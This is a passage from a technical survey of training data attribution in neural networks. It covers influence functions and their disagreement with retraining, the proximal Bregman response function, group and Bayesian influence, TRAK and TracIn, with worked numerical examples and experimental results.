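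They suspect that the validation procedure causes the low correlations. In their MNIST network, the query's loss jumped around during retraining, which suggests that the parameters left the original minimum. They also show two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimates are close to the true effects apart from scale, and in the other they are far off. They conclude that the low correlations do not prove the scores wrong, which is fair, but this does not provide evidence that the scores are right.

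### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement with retraining comes from. They avoided negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a common approximation in work on large models:

G = average over training examples of JᵀH_yJ

J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The formula keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network as linear near its current parameters. For squared error and the usual classification loss, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

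For example, a model might output θ² and have a loss of ½(θ² − t)² on a target t. The second derivative of the loss with respect to θ is 4θ² + 2(θ² − t), and the Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only 4θ². At θ = 1 and t = 4, the second derivative is −2 and the approximation is 4. The two are equal when the model fits the target exactly.

Bae and colleagues go from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measure how far each step moves the network's outputs on the training set.

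| Source of disagreement | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones |
| Proximity gap | Retraining includes a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is the equivalent of damping |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining tries to preserve the trained model's predictions instead of fitting the training labels |
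| Linearisation error | A linear approximation replaces the network, and a quadratic one replaces the loss |
| Solver error | LiSSA's approximate answer replaces the exact solution |

The earlier one-parameter model can illustrate the non-convergence gap. Suppose its training data contains 100 copies each of 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is 3, but training stops early at θ = 2. Resuming with all the data would raise θ to 3, while resuming without one copy of the 6 would raise it to 2.99, so the removal changes θ by −0.01. Comparing 2.99 with the 2 at which training stopped would wrongly suggest that removing the 6 raised θ, because that difference includes the effect of the extra training.

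For each network and data set, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The retraining from scratch reused the original starting parameters and, for as long as the original training had lasted, the same order of batches. These are the average distances for some of their models:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
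| Logistic regression, two medical data sets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Distances in different rows are not comparable because the models have different kinds of outputs. In each neural network's row, the gaps are far larger than the linearisation and solver errors. Those two errors make up the largest share of the total for the transformer, the only language model in the study, at about 5%. Better algorithms for inverting the Hessian would therefore do little to bring the scores closer to the results of retraining.

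In further tests on MNIST digits, wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced every component. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues' experiments, these tests showed no strong relationship with depth across networks of 1 to 15 layers.

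### The target that influence functions do track

If the gaps are differences between questions, one can ask which question influence functions answer. Bae and colleagues call their version of it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training converged, and f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output on the training input xᵢ. To find the effect of removing z, one looks for the θ that minimises

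(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. This is the amount by which the loss at y exceeds a straight-line prediction from yˢ. For half the squared error it comes to ½(y − yˢ)², in which the true label no longer appears. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term, with damping λ, keeps the parameters close to where they were.

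The PBRF measures what would change if one made the trained model slightly worse at z while disturbing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. In the example where training stopped at θ = 2, removing one copy of the 6 changes θ by −0.0134 under the PBRF without damping, and the influence function predicts −0.0133. Neither number includes the rise of about 1 in θ that comes from training for longer.

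The agreement was also good in real networks. The table shows rank correlations between influence scores and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

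The correlations with retraining are lower here than in the experiments of Basu and colleagues, who tested only high-scoring examples, whereas the examples removed here were chosen at random. Noise probably also lowers the correlations, since removing one random digit has very little effect.

Bae and colleagues also tried a fairer form of retraining. They continued training twice from the trained parameters, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. For a two-hidden-layer network on MNIST, this raised the rank correlation from −0.14 to 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the PBRF. Some of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from counting the effect of extra training as part of the effect of removing the example.

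The PBRF is a well-defined quantity that researchers can use to check an algorithm for computing influence. But influence functions match it closely partly by construction, because with the Gauss-Newton Hessian they are a linearised version of the PBRF. A high correlation shows that the linearisation and the solver are accurate, not that the PBRF is the quantity a user needs. The PBRF also depends on λ, which the user has to choose.

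The PBRF seems good enough for finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked every image by its PBRF influence on itself. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. But the original criticism by Basu and colleagues still applies when someone wants to know whether a model retrained without a certain document would make the same mistake.

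### How long the predictions last

Schioppa and colleagues tested how long a local prediction stays accurate during retraining. They used BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a ResNet to classify CIFAR-10 images. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example and continued training, with the same batch order and other random choices as in a run without the change. They did this for 32 training examples, measured the effect on 16 queries after every step, and repeated the whole experiment nine times.

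For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily. Differences in random seeds can't explain these declines, because the experiment held the seeds fixed.

The cause is that small differences between two training runs grow. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the parameters of the two runs, and this limit grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates so far. The distance also grew exponentially in their experiments, although such limits are often much too pessimistic. After enough steps, the change in the parameters is too large for a first-order approximation around the original run to apply.

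They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of further training and should not be tested against retraining from scratch. This is consistent with the PBRF, whose proximity penalty has an effect similar to stopping training after a limited number of steps.

Influence predictions that hold only briefly can still help correct a model. For a query the model got wrong, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the query's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. On BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples that shared the wrong label. On the ResNet, where the scores had predicted the effects less well, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

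### Removing groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether influence functions are even less accurate when many examples are removed at once. They used logistic regression, where the other assumptions hold. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To get groups with large effects, they combined examples with similar features, similar gradients or similarly high scores. They also included random groups.

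The summed scores ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the scores were often far from the groups' true effects, and they usually underestimated the effects of groups that lowered the query's loss. The good ranking is not guaranteed on other data sets, since Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where it fails.

As with the removal of the 6 earlier, the underestimates arise largely because the formula includes curvature that disappears with the group. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction for this. If the group U makes up a fraction p of the n training examples, let

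s = (1/(1 − p)) · (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ̂), summed over the examples z in U

The predicted shift in the parameters is then

s + (p/(1 − p)) (H⁻¹H_U − I) s

where H_U is the average Hessian of the group's examples. Dividing by 1 − p accounts for the larger share of the average loss that each remaining example now has. The other term makes the shift larger in directions where the group has more curvature than the data as a whole.

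For the examples 1, 2 and 6, every Hessian is 1, so the correction term is zero. The second-order formula then gives a shift of 1.5 · (1/3) · (−3) = −1.5 for removing the 6, which is exactly right, while ordinary influence functions give −1. In logistic regression on MNIST, the second-order formula almost always improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% when more than 36% of the data was removed. It helped much less with small random groups. In a network with two hidden layers, neither formula's estimates correlated significantly with the true effects, so adding a second-order term does not fix influence functions for deep networks.

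With the second-order formula, a group's score is no longer the sum of its members' scores, so finding the most influential group requires a search. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions can still be summed, but they don't account for how removing one example changes the effect of another.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an upper bound on the resulting difference from a full Newton step. The bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed, but it is small if different examples have gradients and Hessians in nearly perpendicular directions, as is often the case in data with many features. Duplicates have gradients that point in the same direction, so rescaling cannot be relied on for groups of near copies.

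In one test, the training data included a mislabelled copy of a test image, such as a car labelled "truck". The model was a logistic regression on 2,048 features computed by a frozen network. The rescaled score was close to the true effect of removing the bad image, while the ordinary score was too small. The experiments and theorem cover only convex losses, so they don't show whether rescaling helps when all the layers of a network are trained.

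### Averages over many models

All these tests measure what happens to one particular model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong target, because training on the same data with different random seeds produces a distribution of models. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of some output when models are trained with and without that example.

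There are several ways to measure this difference. Leave-one-out retraining, averaged over seeds, estimates the change in the mean. But an example can matter a great deal without affecting the mean. Suppose every run gives the right answer a probability of 50%. Without a certain training example, half the runs give it 10% and the other half 90%. The mean is still 50%, but the result now depends on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted that some MNIST examples would greatly change the variance but hardly affect the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

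They also offer a reason why influence functions might work in deep networks. Unrolling, which follows a small change in an example's weight through every training step, does not need a convex loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of unrolling after long enough training. The scores may therefore describe how the distribution of trained models shifts, even if they cannot predict where a single run will end. This is a promising answer to the random seed problem, but the demonstrations used small models and mostly relied on unrolling rather than influence functions.

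*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also replaces the single model with a distribution, but one that stays close to a single checkpoint. Parameter settings with a lower training loss are more probable. If a setting's probability is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ wᵢL(zᵢ, θ)), where each training example has a weight wᵢ, then differentiating the average loss on the query q with respect to the weight of z gives

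−Cov(L(q, θ), L(z, θ))

The covariance is positive if nearby settings with lower loss on z also tend to have lower loss on q. More weight on z then lowers the loss on q, so the covariance serves as the influence score.

The covariance is defined without an inverse Hessian, but it agrees with the usual influence formula in simple cases. Near a well-behaved minimum, the sampled parameters are roughly Gaussian with covariance matrix (nH)⁻¹. To first order, the covariance of the two losses is (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), which is the usual influence score. For the training examples 1, 2 and 6 and the query 4, the covariance gives the example 6 a score of 1.06, compared with 1 from the usual formula. If H has no inverse, the covariance still exists as long as something keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

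In practice, the method draws samples by taking gradient steps with added random noise. The paper reports that this works for models with billions of parameters and is as accurate as the best classical approximations. Large training sets are harder, because the method must compute the loss on every training example under study for each sampled setting. With 1,000 samples and a million documents, that is a billion loss evaluations. The classical approach first does a large computation to approximate the Hessian, then computes one gradient per document. The Bayesian method is therefore most attractive for studying a few examples, where that initial computation would not be worthwhile.

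## How does TRAK reduce a neural network to logistic regression?

One way to get influence scores is to learn them from retraining itself. The method in *Datamodels* (2022) is to train many networks on random subsets of the training set, record each network's output on a query, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset. Each training example's coefficient is its score. In the version that Park and colleagues use for comparison, the scores τ minimise

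(1/m) Σⱼ (Σ τᵢ over examples i in Sⱼ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |τᵢ|

where Sⱼ is one of m subsets and f(Sⱼ) is the output of the network trained on it. The penalty λ pulls most scores to zero. Without it, the regression fits the recorded subsets closely but predicts new ones badly.

On CIFAR-10, the predictions for new half-size subsets almost perfectly matched the true outputs, each averaged over 100 networks trained on that subset. The comparison pooled many queries, so some of the agreement comes from some photographs being easier than others. Still, it suggests that a deep network's average output is close to a linear function of which examples it trained on. *DsDm* (2024) notes that the regression finds the right linear scores given enough subsets, but that collecting the outputs takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 networks for CIFAR-10.

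TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) was designed to make similar predictions from a few networks. It has five steps: linearise the network, compress its gradients, apply a formula for logistic regression, average over several networks, and set small scores to zero.

### The linearised network

Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of an example z. TRAK works with the log-odds of that class:

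f(z, θ) = log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds f are 0 when the probability p of the correct class is 50% and about 4.6 when p is 99%. The usual classification loss, −log p, equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the loss for two-class logistic regression. The two classes here are "correct" and "incorrect", so this holds however many classes the network distinguishes.

The first step replaces f with its first-order Taylor approximation around the trained parameters θ̂:

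f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ̂) + g(z)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

where g(z) is the gradient of f at θ̂. Training this approximate model is a logistic regression in which g(z) takes the place of the input features and each example has its own fixed offset. The dot products between these gradients make up the network's neural tangent kernel, and "after" in TRAK's name refers to the kernel at the end of training.

The same approximation would be much less accurate for the loss. If p is 99%, the loss is 0.01 and rises by only about 0.01 for each unit that f falls. If f falls by 4.6 units, the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.056, but p is now 50% and the actual loss is 0.69. TRAK avoids this error by linearising only f and keeping the loss as a curved function of f. Earlier experiments with datamodels also found that log-odds are close to linear in the choice of training examples.

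### Random projection

The second step compresses each gradient. Let d be the number of parameters and P a matrix of random numbers with d rows and k columns, where k is much smaller than d. The projected gradient is

φ(z) = Pᵀg(z)

Each of the projected gradient's k entries is a random weighted sum of all d entries of the original gradient. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, the projection matrix P would take up more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues' software generates its entries as needed instead of storing them. Sindlinger and colleagues use such projections on models with about 10⁸ parameters, storing one compressed gradient per training example and reusing it for every query.

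The usual justification for the random projection is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). With high probability, a suitably scaled random projection of n vectors to on the order of log(n)/ε² dimensions changes every pairwise distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For 50,000 examples and an error of 10%, log(n)/ε² is about 1,080, regardless of the number of parameters. Dot products can be computed from lengths and distances, so the projection roughly preserves them too. But the error in a dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors, so a dot product near zero can have a large relative error.

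Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma does not guarantee that projection preserves influence scores. The scores depend on the inverse of a curvature matrix, and projection changes the matrix before it is inverted. They prove that, without damping, projection is certain to preserve the scores only if k is at least the rank of the original matrix, the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. In a large network, this rank is usually close to the number of training examples.

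With damping λ, k only has to grow with the effective dimension, which is the sum of e/(e + λ) over the matrix's eigenvalues e. Directions with curvature far above λ each add almost 1 to this sum, and those with curvature far below λ each add almost 0. Park and colleagues use no explicit damping, and on one task they set k to 4,000 for 50,000 training examples. Neither guarantee applies there, so their projection has to be justified by experiments.

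### The score from a single model

The third step estimates leave-one-out effects in this logistic regression with a simplified version of the Newton step, applied to the projected gradients. For a training example zᵢ and a query q, the score from one model is

τᵢ(q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(q) and φ(zᵢ) are the projected gradients of the query and the training example. Φ is the matrix whose rows are the training examples' projected gradients, so ΦᵀΦ is only k × k. pᵢ is the probability the trained network gives to the correct class of zᵢ. A positive score means training on zᵢ raised the query's log-odds and therefore lowered its loss.

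The full Newton formula also divides by 1 minus the example's leverage, and it weights each example in ΦᵀΦ by p(1 − p). Park and colleagues dropped both because neither improved the results.

The same score follows from influence functions with Gauss-Newton curvature, which treats the network as linear but keeps the curvature of the loss. As a function of f, the logistic loss on zᵢ has slope −(1 − pᵢ) and curvature pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The gradient of the loss is therefore −(1 − pᵢ)g(zᵢ), and the curvature matrix, summed over the training examples, is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)g(zⱼ)g(zⱼ)ᵀ. Inserting these into the influence formula, with the query's log-odds in place of its loss, gives

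(1 − pᵢ) g(q)ᵀ (Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)g(zⱼ)g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ)

This is TRAK's score for a single model, except that TRAK projects the gradients and leaves out the weights pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). So TRAK on one model is a type of influence function.

For example, suppose k = 2 and the query's projected gradient is (1, 1). The three training examples have projected gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −2), and the network gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. Then

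ΦᵀΦ = [2 2; 2 5]

with a semicolon between the rows. To apply the inverse to the query's gradient, one looks for the vector s that satisfies ΦᵀΦs = (1, 1). The solution is s = (0.5, 0), since 2 · 0.5 = 1 in both rows. Each score is the dot product of s with the example's projected gradient, multiplied by 1 − pᵢ.

| Example | Projected gradient | Dot product with query | Dot product with s | 1 − pᵢ | Score |
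|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | −3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Examples 1 and 2 have the same dot product with the query, but example 2 scores zero. Giving example 2 more weight would raise the second coordinate of the parameters, which would raise the loss on example 3. The first coordinate would fall by the same amount to compensate, and the two changes would cancel out on the query. The scores add up to zero, as they do for any influence function at a minimum, because the gradients of the loss cancel: 0.2 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 1) + 0.2 · (−1, −2) = (0, 0).

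### Averaging and thresholding

Scores for the training data cannot explain differences between networks that are caused by random seeds. The fourth step therefore computes scores from M networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, usually half. TRAK averages the 1 − pᵢ factors separately from the rest of the formula, then multiplies the two averages.

Using subsets also helps with duplicates, because about half of all random half-size subsets contain exactly one of the two copies, and in those subsets that copy matters.

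The fifth step is soft thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This removes noise if only a few examples matter for each query. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two binary classification tasks. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 nonzero scores per query, slightly fewer than the average number of training images in a class.

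### Comparison with other methods

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-2 (only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), ImageNet and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They trained a ResNet-9 on each CIFAR dataset and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For QNLI, they fine-tuned BERT, meaning they continued training the already trained model on this task. For each task, they drew 100 random half-size subsets of the training data, trained five models on each subset and averaged the five outputs. For each of 2,000 queries, they computed the LDS, which is the rank correlation between these averages and the summed scores. The table gives the average LDS, with the number of models used to compute the scores in brackets.

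| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | – | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

TRAK did better than datamodels while using far fewer trained models. On ImageNet, TRAK took 2,920 minutes on one graphics processor, while datamodels took 525,000. Datamodels can do better than TRAK with even more training runs.

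The comparison with influence functions is less fair, because Park and colleagues computed them only for the last layer. LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers. When they also restricted TRAK to the last layer, using 100 models, its LDS on QNLI fell from 0.589 to 0.195, close to the score of about 0.19 for influence functions. Much of TRAK's advantage on that task therefore comes from using gradients for the whole network.

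TRAK's individual scores can differ from those of datamodels even when its LDS is good. Among the CIFAR-10 training images to which datamodels gave a nonzero score, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and those of datamodels was only 0.26, even when TRAK used 100 models. For TracIn and influence functions, the correlation with datamodels was 0.03 or less.

TRAK's scores identified training examples whose removal changed a model's behaviour. Scores computed from 100 models were about as useful as datamodel scores computed from 50,000 models for finding small sets of CIFAR-10 images whose removal flips a prediction. Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 highest-scoring training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. Its similarity score for the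 pair fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered the score by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

### Tracing facts in a language model

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 1.56 million short encyclopedia passages from the FTRACE-TREx benchmark, each with a name blanked out. The benchmark labels each passage with the facts it states. The queries were facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and the task was to find the passages that state them.

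The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage. TRAK, using ten models, scored 0.42 and TracIn scored 0.09. But BM25, a standard keyword search formula that doesn't use the model, scored 0.77.

The picture changed when they removed passages and fine-tuned again. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned and removed the top 500 passages for each, according to either TRAK or BM25. Because of overlaps, this came to about 18,000 passages with each method. A third training set left out all 10,780 passages that state any of the 50 facts. Accuracy on these facts had been 100%. It fell by 34% without TRAK's passages, by 10% without BM25's and by 12% without those that state the facts. (A chart in the conference version by Park and colleagues puts the last two at 12% and 16.5%, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

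The model could still produce most of the facts after the removal of every passage labelled as stating them. Some labels may be missing, but Park and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large gap. The model might combine facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It might also learn how nationalities are named from a sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria Bulgarian, and apply the pattern to a person from Korea. Keyword search finds text that supports an answer, which can differ from the text that led the model to give it. The comparison with BM25 is fairer, since those two removals were almost the same size.

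### What the linear model and the ensemble contribute

Park and colleagues changed one part of TRAK at a time to see which parts matter. These are the results for ensembles on CIFAR-2, with k = 2,000 for the variants of the formula and no thresholding.

| Variant | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.499 |
| Without (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | 0.056 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| With the weights p(1 − p) restored | 0.403 |
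| With the leverage correction restored | 0.499 |
| Averaging complete scores instead of their two parts | 0.416 |
| Averaging the models' kernels before computing scores | 0.120 |

The inverse matrix is by far the most important part of the formula. Without it, TRAK compares gradients directly, much as TracIn does, and gets the same LDS of 0.056 as TracIn with 100 models. Averaging over many models therefore doesn't make up for leaving out how the other training examples constrain the parameters.

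But the linear model is also weak without the ensemble. On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and about 0.5 with 100. Even the one-model score was higher than that of any earlier gradient-based method in the comparison, but roughly four-fifths of the 100-model score came from the additional models.

Part of this gain may come from how the test works, because the LDS measures average outputs of models trained on random halves of the data, and the models in TRAK's ensemble are trained the same way. Park and colleagues also checked subsets containing 75% of the data, and the scores still predicted outputs well, though somewhat less accurately.

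As the projection dimension k grew, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 rose and then fell, and it peaked at a larger k for larger ensembles. Park and colleagues suggest that compression acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise. This is plausible because, in the extreme case where k equals the number of training examples and ΦᵀΦ is invertible, TRAK's formula gives every training example a score of exactly zero on every other training example. The linear model then has enough parameters to fit each example separately.

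### Ensembles when only one large model exists

TRAK takes M times the compute needed to train one model and calculate its gradients on the whole data set. That is manageable for a ResNet-9, but the developer of a large language model normally has only one finished training run. Park and colleagues found that checkpoints can replace some of the extra runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. They didn't report results for 100 checkpoints from a single run.

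In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make variants of a trained model instead. One method uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each new selection gives a slightly different model without extra training. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-2, TRAK with dropout variants of five models had a higher LDS than TRAK with 25 separately trained models. On a transformer trained on piano music, variants of one model did better than ten separate models.

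The other method uses LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. Deng and colleagues trained three sets of these matrices for the music model, each on a random half of the data. The LDS was similar to that of five separate models, but training took 78% less time and computing the scores took 61% less.

They also tried using dropout only to average the 1 − pᵢ factors, taking all the gradients from the original models. This worked about as well as full dropout and roughly halved the scoring time. Much of the benefit of dropout therefore seems to come from steadier estimates of how well the model has learned each training example. When a network has memorised its training data, pᵢ is close to 1 for nearly every example, so the differences in 1 − pᵢ from a single model may be mostly noise.

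These results come from fairly small networks and training sets of 5,000 examples. Variants of one model also share the effects of its random seed, which may or may not be a drawback, depending on the question. Someone who wants to predict the effect of retraining should average over seeds. But if they want to know why one deployed model gave a particular answer, averaging over other models could hide the examples that mattered in that run.

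### Does the linear model describe retrained networks?

The gradients g(z) change while real networks train. In theory, they would hardly change if a network were extremely wide, and the linear model would then describe the entire training run. On CIFAR-10, with 100 models and k = 1,000, TRAK's LDS was 0.100 when training stopped after one pass through the data, 0.265 after ten passes and 0.308 after 25. Early checkpoints should have done nearly as well if the gradients had stayed the same, although changes in the probabilities pᵢ during training could also explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK may describe only the later stage of training, after the network's features have stabilized.

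Different runs also seem to end with different kernels. Averaging the kernels before computing scores gave an LDS of only 0.120, so no single linear model appears to represent the whole ensemble well.

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) calculated how much error each step adds compared with exact leave-one-out retraining. They considered two extremes: a query that is itself the training example and a query unrelated to it. In both cases, the error from linearising can be as large as the true effect. The error from the Newton step is smaller by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of training examples. But the true effects are much larger for related examples than for unrelated ones, and the linear model preserves this gap. TRAK can therefore still separate strong influences from weak ones, although its exact ranking is unreliable.

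Projection from d dimensions to k can bring the scores of related and unrelated examples closer together, because it shrinks the former by a factor of about k/d and the latter by only √(k/d). In a simulated problem with three classes and 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile for related examples by the 95th percentile for unrelated ones. This ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 for the linear model's scores before projection. It fell to 1.11 when k was half the number of parameters and to 0.42 when k was a tenth, so that many related examples scored below unrelated ones.

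For mT5-small, Park and colleagues set k to about 0.001% of the number of parameters, and TRAK still found passages that mattered. The proofs by Tong and colleagues don't apply to mT5-small, because they cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. TRAK probably worked there because a large network's curvature is concentrated in relatively few directions. The same concentration lets Hu and colleagues guarantee good results from small projections with damping.

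The analysis by Tong and colleagues also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, so it doesn't cover differences between random starts. The LDS experiments do, since every image classifier in them started from new random parameters. The single-model LDS of 0.096 on CIFAR-2 is therefore the most direct evidence on these differences, and it suggests that one linearised network predicts little about another network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning is an easier case because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters. That may be why TRAK's highest LDS was on QNLI, though the tasks also differ in how noisy their outputs are.

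## How does TracIn read influence from saved checkpoints?

TracIn goes back over the training run and adds up how much each training example lowered the query's loss, whereas TRAK and influence functions start from a finished model. Pruthi and colleagues first define an ideal score that is almost never practical to compute, then approximate it with gradients, and finally replace the full training run with a handful of saved checkpoints.

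### The ideal score

Suppose training uses one example per step, and let θₜ be the parameters just before step t. The ideal score of a training example z on a query q is

Σ (L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)), summed over the steps t that used z

As mentioned earlier, these scores add up to the total fall in the query's loss. This is because every step belongs to exactly one example, so adding the scores of all the examples counts each of the T steps once:

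(L(q, θ₀) − L(q, θ₁)) + (L(q, θ₁) − L(q, θ₂)) + … + (L(q, θ_{T−1}) − L(q, θ_T))

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these losses cancel and leave L(q, θ₀) − L(q, θ_T).

The definition fails for batches because one example's share of the drop depends on the other examples' effects. In the one-parameter model with half the squared distance as its loss, a query of 4 has a loss of 8 at θ = 0. One step on a batch of 2 and 6, with a learning rate of 1, moves θ to 4 and reduces that loss to 0. The 2 contributes 1 to that movement and the 6 contributes 3. The 2's part lowers the loss by 3.5 if it is applied first, but by only 0.5 if it is applied second, because the 6 has already moved θ to 3. Splitting the 8 equally doesn't work either because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey, an equal split can't distinguish the examples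 in a batch that helped from those that hurt.

The ideal score also requires knowing the query before training starts, since someone has to measure its loss after every step.

### Two approximations

To first order, the drop in the query's loss at one step is η times the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. With a batch of b examples, the parameters move by the average of b separate movements, so the estimated drop is a sum of b terms and each example gets its own:

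(η/b) ∇L(q, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ)

In the batch above, the 2 gets a score of 4 and the 6 gets a score of 12. It is now clear how to divide the drop in loss between them, but the total of 16 is twice the true drop because a learning rate of 1 is far too high for a first-order approximation.

The last stage, TracInCP, uses only checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)·∇L(q, θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i

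Here ηᵢ is the learning rate between the previous checkpoint and checkpoint i. The formula assumes that training uses each example once in that interval, and it substitutes the parameters saved at checkpoint i for those the model had when it trained on the example.

To see what each approximation loses, suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains once on 1, 2 and 6, in that order, with a learning rate of 0.1. The query is again 4. The steps move θ to 0.1, 0.29 and 0.861, and the query's loss falls from 8 to 7.605, 6.882 and then 4.927.

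| Training example | Ideal score | First-order score | Final checkpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.723 | 0.741 | 0.358 |
| 6 | 1.955 | 2.118 | 1.613 |
| Total | 3.07 | 3.26 | 2.01 |

The first-order scores are slightly too high because they approximate the query's loss with a straight line, while the true loss flattens as θ approaches 4. In this model the error is half the square of the step's length, so it is 0.005 for the first step and 0.163 for the last and longest one.

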